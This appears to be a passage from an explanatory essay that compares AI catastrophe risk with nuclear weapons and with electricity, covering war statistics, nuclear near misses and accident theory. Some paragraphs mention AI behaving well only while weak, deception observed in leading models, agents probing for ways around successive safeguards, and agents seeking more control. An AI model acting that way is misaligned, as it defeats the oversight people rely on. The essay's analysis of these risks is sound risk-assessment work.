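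Spagat and colleagues get stronger results when they divide deaths by world population, because the population has grown so much. This is the right measure of an average person's risk of dying in battle, but for someone worried about the largest wars, it matters more that such wars have been about as frequent as before.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues suggest that the largest wars are still possible. They studied how battle deaths change from one year of a war to the next, using conflicts from 1946 to 2008, all in the nuclear age. Each further year of fighting carries about a 1 percent risk that annual deaths rise tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tend to become less deadly, but the team found no such tendency in wars between states. Only 18 interstate conflicts in their data lasted more than a year, so this is weak evidence that nothing restrains big wars. In an article from Ohio State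 University's Mershon Center, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller attributed the apparent decline in war to luck and said that the process of escalation behind the two world wars still exists.

### Too few large wars to settle it

Clauset admits that 95 wars, few of them large, give any test little power to detect a real change. His exponent is so uncertain that, within two standard errors of his estimate, the chance of a war with 7,061 battle deaths growing to the size of the Second World War ranges from about 1 in 21 to about 1 in 180. Nuclear weapons could have made the largest wars several times rarer or several times more common, and no one could tell from these data.

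Spagat and colleagues simulated wars that became 30 percent less frequent after 1950 and checked how often their test would detect the decline. It would do so less than half the time for wars above the median size, and even less often for rarer, larger wars.

Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has shown that the bomb made war deadlier, but they can't conclude that it had no effect, because the data would probably look the same if the effect were large. For the same reason, people who credit the bomb with keeping the peace can't use the data to show that it did.

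### Mueller's argument and deterrence

The political scientist John Mueller argued in a 1988 essay, *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, that the great powers had enough reasons not to fight even without the bomb. Their leaders remembered the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union had won it and were fairly content with the result, and Soviet leaders put their hopes in revolutions abroad more than in invading Western Europe. Mueller compared nuclear war and another conventional world war to jumps from the fiftieth floor and the fifth. The first is worse, but people who enjoy life avoid both. According to Spagat and colleagues, he also believes that more and more people have come to see war as a stupid way to settle disputes.

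In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller also argues that alarm about nuclear weapons has cost a great deal of money and encouraged bad wars, while the feared disasters have not happened. He lists 20 obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome to build and deliver a nuclear bomb. Even with a 50 percent chance of overcoming each one, the group's chance of overcoming them all would be about one in a million. With a one in three chance at each, it would be about one in 3.5 billion.

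The multiplication is less convincing than it looks, because it treats the obstacles as independent. A group with the money and skill to obtain enriched uranium is much more likely than most to find a competent engineer and a lorry. Several groups might also try, or one might try again, which would raise the overall chance of success. The calculation does show that a plot with many steps is harder than any single step suggests, and the same applies to AI scenarios with many steps.

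The main rival explanation is deterrence, the idea that leaders avoid war with a nuclear power because they expect nuclear retaliation to destroy their own country. Nautilus lists it alongside democracy, economic pacts and the United Nations among the proposed causes of the long peace. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, replied to Mueller in 1988 that nuclear weapons differ from older ones in more than the number of people they kill. A country could win a conventional war with its cities still standing, but a nuclear war could destroy both sides' cities within hours, whoever was ahead on the battlefield. The memory of the First World War had also not been enough to prevent the Second, which began only 21 years after the First ended.

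Mueller's side can cite some cases that are awkward for deterrence. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it was widely believed to have the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Defenders of deterrence can answer that neither attack threatened the nuclear state's home cities, though Israel's leaders were less sure of this at the time. Defenders can also cite the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. Spagat and colleagues describe it as the war in which the superpowers learned to fight limited wars and manage their rivalry, after it had come dangerously close to going nuclear.

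The absence of large wars is more or less reassuring depending on which explanation is right. If Mueller is right, nuclear weapons added little danger because few leaders wanted the kind of war in which they would use them. If deterrence is the right explanation, nuclear weapons did change the record by preventing large wars, but they also created a constant risk of a far worse one. A sceptic who draws reassurance about AI from this record also has to say what would prevent disaster there. Fear of retaliation can restrain a government, but it does nothing to prevent accidents.

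### What 81 quiet years imply

Probability theory has a standard way to estimate the rate of something that has not happened. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible yearly risk, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. After *n* years with *s* events, the estimated chance of an event in the next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no nuclear attack in 81 years this gives 1/83, or about 1.2 percent.

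A 95 percent upper bound is the highest yearly risk at which 81 quiet years would still have at least a 5 percent chance of happening. If *p* is the yearly risk, the chance of 81 quiet years is (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3.6 percent. Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/n, where *n* is the number of years, which gives 3.7 percent.

These small annual risks add up over a century. The table also includes two variants. One uses the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low risks. The other starts the count in 1945 instead of just after it, so the record has one year with nuclear attacks out of 82.

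| Method | Risk per year | Risk over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 46% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 70% |
| Laplace's rule, counting 1945 | 2.4% | 91% |
| 95% upper bound | 3.7% | 98% |

The 70 percent figure is based on a yearly risk that stays at exactly 1.2 percent. If we instead keep applying Laplace's rule, the estimated yearly risk falls after each further year without a nuclear attack, and the chance of at least one attack in the next hundred years is 55 percent.

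The sceptic's central fact, eighty-one years without a nuclear attack, is compatible with a serious risk on any of these figures. If the yearly risk were 10 percent, the chance of going that long without an attack would be about 1 in 5,000, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. It is hardly any evidence against a yearly risk of 1 percent, which would give a 44 percent chance of the same record.

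The method is crude. It treats 1962 and 1995 as equally dangerous, though Ord puts the risk from the Cuban Missile Crisis alone at 10 percent or more, as much as eight ordinary years at Laplace's rate. It also ignores the many false alarms and accidents, which are evidence about risk even though none led to nuclear war. The risk may also fall the longer peace lasts. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured 2,369 gaps between successive armed disputes between the same two states. A constant risk fitted the gaps poorly. They followed a power law up to about 55 years, as expected if two states become less likely to clash the longer they go without a dispute. But most of those disputes were threats and skirmishes, and the same pattern would appear if some pairs of states were more prone to disputes than others.

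Estimates based on more than the count alone are similar. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (Wilson, Payne and Boyd, 2023), a study of how New Zealand could feed itself after a nuclear war, cites earlier estimates of around 1 percent a year for inadvertent nuclear war and 0.3 to 3 percent a year for all types. Wilson, Payne and Boyd suspect that both are now too low, because Russia has invaded Ukraine and some arsenals have grown. An annual risk of 0.3 to 3 percent amounts to a risk of 26 to 95 percent over a century.

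### The survivorship effect

A quiet record can also mislead because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to write it down, so every historian finds a past without one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions.

Their basic model has two quantities. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and *Q* the chance that observers survive it. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

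PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent, the share is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. Survivors who took their own past as a fair sample would estimate the risk at about 9 percent when it was really 50 percent. As *Q* approaches zero, so would their estimate.

The effect is much weaker for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to notice. In the highest estimate, 5 billion of 8 billion people die. With 3/8 of people surviving, a true risk of 50 percent would look like 27 percent, so the record would understate it by a factor of less than two. Survivorship also cannot explain the absence of regional wars or single detonations, since these would leave nearly everybody alive.

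Some critics reject the argument even for disasters that kill everyone. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where humanity had a 90 percent chance of being extinct by now, or a safe one, where the chance was 10 percent. Our survival was nine times as likely in the safe world, so ordinary probability theory favours that world by nine to one. Defenders of the argument answer that no observer could have seen anything else, so the observation carries no information. The philosopher John Leslie gave a well-known reply to that kind of reasoning in *Universes* (1989). A prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that all the marksmen have missed should suspect that they meant to miss, rather than dismiss the matter because otherwise nobody would be there to wonder about it.

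Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but the estimates for nuclear war don't depend on settling that question. It matters more for AI, because the worst scenarios end in extinction. Even for AI, it is only a reason not to take too much comfort from having survived, and gives no reason to think the risk is high.

### Past forecasts of nuclear war

In December 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that, unless governments restrained the arms race, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years at most. None went off except in tests, even though the arms race went on, more countries joined it, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986. Snow's defenders can say that the 1963 treaty against tests above ground was the sort of restraint he wanted, but if the treaty is enough to excuse the forecast,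 it's hard to see what could have counted against it.

In 2004 Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, judged that on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. The next year Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in security and proliferation. On average they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at 16 percent within five years and 29 percent within ten. No nuclear attack had occurred by the end of the ten years in 2015.

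Mueller treats predictions like these as a record of alarmism. That seems fair for Snow, but one decade without a nuclear attack is only weak evidence against the Lugar average, because an event forecast at 29 percent should fail to happen 71 percent of the time. The average works out at about 3.4 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of no attack would be almost 50 percent for the 21 years from 2005 to 2026, but only about 6 percent for the whole period since 1945, which suggests the figure was too high unless the danger had grown.

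More recent forecasts are much lower. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year.

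These figures are for a catastrophe, not any nuclear attack, so they don't contradict Laplace's 1.2 percent. All three could be consistent if between one in five and one in 25 nuclear attacks led to 10 million deaths. Even the superforecasters' 1 percent implies at least 4,800 expected deaths a year, nearly double the yearly average since 1945, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

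## The case for comparing AI with electricity and computers instead

Some people think it is a mistake to compare AI with nuclear weapons. They would compare it with the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which changed almost everything people do, but over decades and through millions of separate decisions. They disagree both with people who stress how many people nuclear weapons could kill and with people who stress how few they have killed, because both groups consider the nuclear comparison sensible.

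The choice of reference class matters a lot for a risk estimate. Electricity kills people every year, mostly one at a time, through bad wiring and fallen cables. A forecaster who compares AI to electricity will expect many accidents and abuses but will see no particular reason to expect a disaster larger than any on record.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call electricity and computers *general-purpose technologies*, which they usually identify by three criteria. Such technologies keep improving for a long time, have many different uses across many industries, and spur further inventions, because most of their benefits come from the machines, methods and skills that people develop around them. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses these criteria to study how general-purpose technologies change war.

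The criteria exclude many technologies. Factories everywhere use screws, but only to fasten things together. Aircraft engines have improved enormously and led to other inventions, but they have few uses. Historians disagree about which technologies qualify, but nearly all historians include the steam engine, electricity, and information and communications technology.

Nuclear fission does not qualify as a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe say that its military applications were essentially limited to nuclear weapons. On the civilian side, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

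AI easily meets the criterion of wide use. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect AI to advance very fast, cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. But much of this early use was light. The study behind the 40 percent figure found that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

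Even people who expect AI's effects to be slow agree that it is improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. They see a widening gap between these tasks and open-ended work such as AI research, where expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced. They still expect capabilities to keep rising fast.

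The evidence that AI spurs further inventions is more mixed, because people have had less time to make them. AI has led to new kinds of code editor, and Google has built language models into the tools it uses to search open-source software for flaws. In medicine, Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. To get the full benefit, someone would have to find faster ways to test drugs and persuade regulators to accept them.

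By the economists' criteria, then, AI is a general-purpose technology or soon will be. But none of the criteria concerns danger, and a technology could meet all of them and still have one application that kills millions. Any reassurance therefore has to come from how such technologies spread.

### How slow adoption might limit harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan puts AI's impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, which meets the usual definition of transformative AI. He and Kapoor differ from people who fear a catastrophe mainly over how fast the change will come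 and whether people will stay in control of AI.

A new AI method has little effect on the world until someone builds a product with it, people start using the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. With electricity, these steps took a long time. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the whole factory. Productivity statistics showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

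Slow adoption can limit harm because mistakes come to light while little depends on the technology. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, where losing did no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each version had to be safe enough before developers could test it more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar step-by-step testing for any AI system that people might trust with important decisions. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off long before they considered giving it control of anything larger.

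Under this account, the harms are also numerous and local, so the people responsible usually bear the consequences. Regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, a self-driving company with a worse safety record than its competitor Waymo, and Cruise fell behind. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners all cut corners on safety until regulation made that expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor think the right nuclear analogy for AI accidents is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not reactors, because a reactor accident hurts the country that owns it.

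This mechanism relies on failures showing up early. An AI system that behaved well while it had little power and badly once it had more would pass every low-stakes trial. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but consider it an engineering problem that developers can solve with testing, monitoring and AI tools for detecting deception. They may be right, but electric motors never behaved differently during inspections, so the history of electrification provides no evidence on this point.

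The mechanism also relies on cautious users setting the pace, but AI Futures Project objects that the most aggressive adopters will set it. To explain why institutions are slow to trust AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed much worse in practice than in its developer's tests. AI Futures Project replies that doctors started asking chatbots for advice without waiting for their hospitals. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the adopters that matter most for catastrophe, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. If a company's own AI speeds up its research, the slow reorganisation of factories and hospitals won't hold that research back.

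### From slow adoption to the risk of catastrophe

Most people who compare AI with electricity and computers are arguing about policy, so their views on catastrophe are hard to find. Horowitz and Kahn mainly want to stop governments from copying nuclear controls, since AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium. On risk, they say AI "is not itself a weapon" and that nobody yet knows whether it helps unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. They treat AI as one of several things that could help a country acquire such weapons, along with having more physics PhDs.

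Horowitz and Kahn also think that AI's strategic value rises by degrees, whereas even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. This implies that AI will not suddenly raise capacity far above the record. But AI Frontiers makes an exception for superintelligence, which might give its creator a lasting advantage over everyone else. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, which is a reason to doubt that it will arrive. If it did, their argument from gradual change would not apply, and many people who fear an AI catastrophe have superintelligence in mind.

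Someone can reject the nuclear comparison without expecting less danger from AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, thought the differences outweighed the similarities, but they listed catastrophic risk among the similarities. Reactors can run without bomb-grade material, so inspectors can tell a power programme from a weapons programme. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists synthesise new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero also thought it nearly impossible to prevent misuse of a model once its developer had released it. They thought AI's generality makes release more likely, because many more people could cause it.

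*Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reviews a 2024 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by dominating a few new industries. This makes one country less likely to gain a decisive lead overnight and so weakens one motive for a reckless race, though the theory doesn't address how many people a war with AI might kill.

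Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies affect war broadly, after long delays and in ways that hardly anyone can foresee at the start. Steam engines, for example, were at first used only to pump water out of mines. In the late 1940s, a US government survey estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the country's needs. A forecaster who considers AI a general-purpose technology should therefore be unsure what its worst uses will be, rather than expect them to be mild.

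Narayanan and Kapoor, who address catastrophe most directly, consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which acts against the intentions of its developer or user, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They use "speculative" to mean that the true risk might be zero. They think research could show whether AI systems are prone to catastrophic misalignment, just as further measurements settled whether an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032. Astronomers had put the chance of that impact at about 2 percent in early 2025. By contrast, more observation is unlikely to settle a 10 percent forecast of nuclear war within a decade.

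The distinction helps in deciding what to study, but it does not make the risk small. Until the measurements came in, 2 percent was the right estimate for the asteroid. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives no such estimate for AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk has no useful reference class. They use electricity to predict how fast AI will spread, not as a base rate for catastrophe.

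They also set out to describe the median outcome, which limits what we can conclude from their argument about tail risk. Most houses never burn down, but their owners still buy fire insurance. Someone could accept their whole argument about slow adoption and still think that AI has a 5 percent chance of killing hundreds of millions of people. The class is too small to rule that out, because nearly all historians agree on only three members. Even if one in five such technologies led to a catastrophe, there would be about an even chance that none of the three did.

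Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the limits of their argument. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they say that slow adoption supports their forecast for jobs but not their view of deliberate misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their view of misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb attacks. They don't expect this to go smoothly. In the internet's early days, 15-year-olds could briefly knock major websites offline, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids exposed.

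In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan added that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example because AI starts to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. These qualifications are sensible, but they mean that forecasters can't use the history of electricity to assess the main routes to catastrophe.

### Railways, factories and chemistry in war

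General-purpose technologies have also done large-scale harm by making it possible to fight enormous wars. Railways moved armies of millions and kept them supplied. Factories that mass-produced sewing machines and cars could also mass-produce rifles and tanks. From 1913 German chemists made ammonia from nitrogen in the air on an industrial scale. This supplied farmers with fertiliser and, after a British blockade cut off imported nitrates during the First World War, supplied the army with explosives.

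Ding and Dafoe trace the same pattern for electricity. The Prussian army mobilised quickly against France in 1870, partly because of its efficient telegraph service. By 1914 about half of Britain's battle fleet could fire its guns together from one central position, using electrical instruments. Electricity also raised factory output, which let countries make more weapons. Ding and Dafoe think that scholars of military AI neglect this indirect effect because they concentrate on particular weapons such as armed drones.

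General-purpose technologies have contributed to far more deaths than nuclear weapons. The atomic bombs caused only a tiny share of the deaths in the Second World War, and the war could not have grown so large without engines, railways, radio and mass production. Classing AI as a general-purpose technology instead of comparing it with nuclear weapons therefore still groups it with technologies that helped produce the deadliest war on record.

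Defenders of grouping AI with electricity and computers can reasonably reply that the wars of the Three Kingdoms killed a far larger share of humanity than the Second World War did, without any industry behind them. Industry also kept many people alive, which is one reason so many more people were available to fight.

The history of industrial war undermines the idea that slow adoption keeps harm small. Steam railways had been carrying passengers for more than eighty years by 1914. Governments had plenty of time to adapt, and they used some of it to plan how to move their armies to the front by train. However, this history doesn't show that general-purpose technologies raise the share of people killed above past highs.

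Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own study. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but military use is how earlier technologies of this kind contributed to the most deaths.

### When a general technology contains a weapon

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons are comparing a whole field with one application of another. A closer match for AI would be nuclear physics, which has produced medical scans and power stations as well as bombs. But the usefulness of medical scans doesn't show that nuclear physics is safe, because the worst case depends on the most destructive thing that anyone could build with it.

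Nuclear weapons also came before nuclear power stations. The first station to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954, nine years after Hiroshima. Cost, regulation and public fear then slowed the spread of civilian nuclear power, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. These obstacles did not delay the bomb, because the US government built it for its own use and didn't need anyone else to adopt it.

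AI could likewise include a weapon, such as a system that designs pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders would help against attackers whether or not they used AI. This is a good argument for screening, but it doesn't show how much AI would add to the damage if screening failed.

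The harm a general-purpose technology can do depends on the worst weapon it makes possible, as the history of explosives shows. Dynamite was invaluable to miners and railway builders. Terrorists soon used it to kill people and frighten governments, but nobody could have killed a hundred million people with it. When Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, a forecaster could not have learned from its usefulness in quarries whether the worst explosive ever made would be able to destroy a building or a city. Similarly, we can't infer how destructive AI's worst application could be from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology.

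### Using both classes at once

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the comparison with electricity for AI's economic effects but rejects it for safety, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to him. Growth has been average and American unemployment is below 5 percent, as he would expect with a normal technology. But he argues that every general-purpose technology brings new risks that earlier technologies don't help anyone predict, and that AI is stranger than most because even its developers don't know all the dangers in advance. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay disputes his choice of comparisons less than his conclusion that strict government controls are needed.

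*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* goes further by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing. It treats AI as "governable in its median effects, but potentially singular in its tail risks". This is more useful than putting all of AI in one class, because most uses of AI, like most uses of electricity, are harmless however bad the worst one might be. The distinction also explains how Narayanan and Ord can both be right about a good deal, since Narayanan describes the usual outcome and Ord describes the worst.

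The paper proposes five tests for whether AI has left the normal path of technological change. They ask whether

- simple trends still predict how well models perform
- AI systems improve themselves without human oversight
- audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm
- computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years

These are reasonable things to watch, but in 1950 nuclear weapons would have looked like a normal technology on at least three of the five tests. They did not improve themselves, scarce materials limited how many a country could build, and most people's jobs and schools carried on much as before. Yet the paper itself attributes a "civilization-scale tail risk" to nuclear weapons. The tests are better at detecting rapid social change than a rise in capacity.

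A forecaster can reasonably use different reference classes for different questions, using electricity to estimate how fast AI will be adopted and nuclear weapons to estimate the worst case. The estimate then depends on how much weight the forecaster gives each class.

| | If AI resembles nuclear weapons | If AI resembles electricity and computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity** | Can rise far above the record within about fifteen years | Rises over decades as industries and armies reorganise, and can still support a world war |
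| **Release** | A few governments decide, or an accident happens while weapons are on alert | Millions of users cause accidents and misuse, and governments use the technology in wars |
| **Severity** | No deaths in most years, but possibly hundreds of millions or billions in a single war | Small and local in most cases, but tens of millions in the worst wars |
| **Warning time** | A few years between the scientific discovery and the first weapon, then minutes or hours before an attack | Decades for most economic and military effects, but much less for an attacker who can use the technology at once |

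## Weapons that people use and AI agents that act on their own

A nuclear warhead stays in its bunker until somebody moves it, but an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction) can do things that nobody asked for. Many people who think AI could be worse than nuclear weapons start from this difference. If they are right, an AI agent could cause a catastrophe without any person deciding to cause one. Their critics answer that people still make the decisions that matter, because people build these systems, switch them on and give them their tasks.

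### How release could happen

A nuclear weapon could explode in five ways. A government can decide to attack, as the United States did twice in 1945. A smaller war can escalate until one side uses its nuclear weapons. Leaders can retaliate after a warning system wrongly reports an attack. A weapon can explode by accident in a crash or a fire. Somebody with access to a weapon can use it without orders. In every case except the accident, a person decides to fire, even if that person is misinformed or has no authority.

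AI can cause a catastrophe in three main ways. People can misuse it, a fault or a wrong setting can make it do harm, or an agent can pursue aims that nobody intended.

| Route to nuclear release | Closest AI counterpart | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Misuse, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen | Well: a person chooses to attack |
| Escalation | A conflict that AI makes faster or harder to follow | Partly: AI adds to an existing danger |
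| False alarm | People act on a wrong answer from an AI system | Well: a person decides on bad information |
| Accidental explosion | A fault or wrong setting leads an AI system to do harm | Partly: a bomb explodes once, but a running system can keep acting |
| Unauthorised use | An employee misuses a model without permission | Well: a person abuses access |
| No counterpart | An agent pursues aims that nobody intended | Not at all |

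An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is somewhat like an officer who fires without orders. Armed forces guard against this by screening officers, requiring two people to act together, and locking weapons with codes that only the leadership can issue. These precautions work because the officer and the weapon are separate. An AI agent is both, so a developer can't take the weapon away from an untrustworthy agent without also losing the useful work it does.

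A Soviet system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, is the closest that nuclear arsenals have come to acting on their own. Perimeter could pass on the authority to launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership. Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic but left the final step to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.

Governments still seem unwilling to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that they won't because nobody has data from real nuclear wars to train such a system on, an enemy could feed it false inputs, and few leaders would hand over the most important decision of their lives. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests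 for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions.

The essay warns that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. AI can fuel an arms race, mislead commanders with fakes and errors, and guide weapons that arrive with less warning. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and AI Frontiers predicts that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles will cut this to under 10 minutes. This is a good argument about escalation and false alarms, but it doesn't cover an AI agent that causes harm without involving nuclear weapons.

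### Four nuclear near misses

Early on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs leaked fuel and broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. Each bomb had a yield of about 3.8 megatons, some 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. One came down under its parachute and went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion, ending with a firing signal when it hit the ground.

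Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, reviewed the Goldsboro accident in 1969. Of the bomb's four safety devices, one didn't work in the air, and the aircraft's breakup had defeated two more. The last, a low-voltage switch still set to "safe", prevented an explosion that nobody on the ground could have stopped. Jones thought an electrical short during the breakup could plausibly have closed that switch.

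The danger on the Soviet submarine B-59, on 27 October 1962, came largely from poor communication. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining this signal, but Soviet captains later said they had never received it. The crew had been out of touch with Moscow, and the temperature on board was above 45°C. The Americans didn't know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

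The story that Vasili Arkhipov talked the captain out of firing comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, and some other veterans have questioned it. In Arkhipov's 1997 account, the worst moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft fired around it and dazzled the men on the bridge. In both accounts, the outcome depended on a few exhausted officers.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Data simulating an attack for an exercise had entered the live warning computer. Missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars, which didn't depend on the failed computer system, and found no missiles, so they called off the alarm.

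Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alerts. Petrov reported them as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radar showed no missiles. He later said he had been far from certain.

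Petrov may not deserve the sole credit that popular accounts often give him for preventing a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch, and his superiors might also have waited for the radar. Even so, relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were very tense. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and a confident report of an attack would have left the leadership only minutes to decide.

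People stopped three of these four incidents, which seems to be some evidence that human judgment is the main safeguard against nuclear war. But the sample is biased, because we would remember a false alarm that nobody stopped as a war. People have also caused every death from nuclear weapons in war so far. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the warning systems, locks and chain of command were irrelevant, because the president had approved the bombings and the crews obeyed.

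### Perrow, Sagan and accidents in complex systems

People who study organisations have long disagreed about whether luck or good design prevented disaster in these cases. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are both complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. He thought extra safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity.

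Researchers at Berkeley took the opposite view. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which handle dangerous work every day with very few accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup systems, leaders who prioritize safety, and junior staff with the authority to halt an operation.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the optimists to do well, since few organisations have more reason to avoid accidents. But he found many more close calls in the archives than he had expected, and ended up closer to Perrow's view. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed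 with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan's own contribution was to show how organisations fail to learn from such events. Commanders have careers and budgets to protect, so they play down mistakes or blame a junior operator. Fixing one fault also doesn't prevent a different one. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force built a separate site for testing warning software, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused new false alarms. The system constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles so that operators would notice if a line went dead, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

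The optimists can reply that no accident has caused a nuclear explosion and no false alarm has led to a launch. That is a real achievement, but Perrow's theory doesn't predict how soon the worst accident will happen, so 81 years without nuclear war can't refute it. The theory is therefore hard to test, and it is more useful as a warning about how engineers calculate risk. Suppose a weapon has three safeguards, and each fails in one emergency out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one emergency out of a million. At Goldsboro, a single event defeated two safeguards at once, so a calculation that assumed independence would have greatly underestimated the risk.

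Safeguards may be even more likely to fail together when they are meant to contain AI agents. A valve in a power station fails because it is worn or badly made, whereas an agent that meets a barrier may try dozens of ways around it, and the skill that gets it past one barrier will often help with the others. If three safeguards each have a one in a hundred chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million if the failures are independent, but one in a hundred if every agent that beats the first can also beat the other two.

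### Fear, conscience and deterrence

Several writers conclude that AI is a worse danger than the bomb because it may be able to act without people. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari points out that a bomb can't choose its target or invent a more powerful bomb. AI can make decisions and create new ideas, so Harari calls it an agent rather than a tool. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that an agent that can set its own subgoals will discover that getting more control helps with almost any goal.

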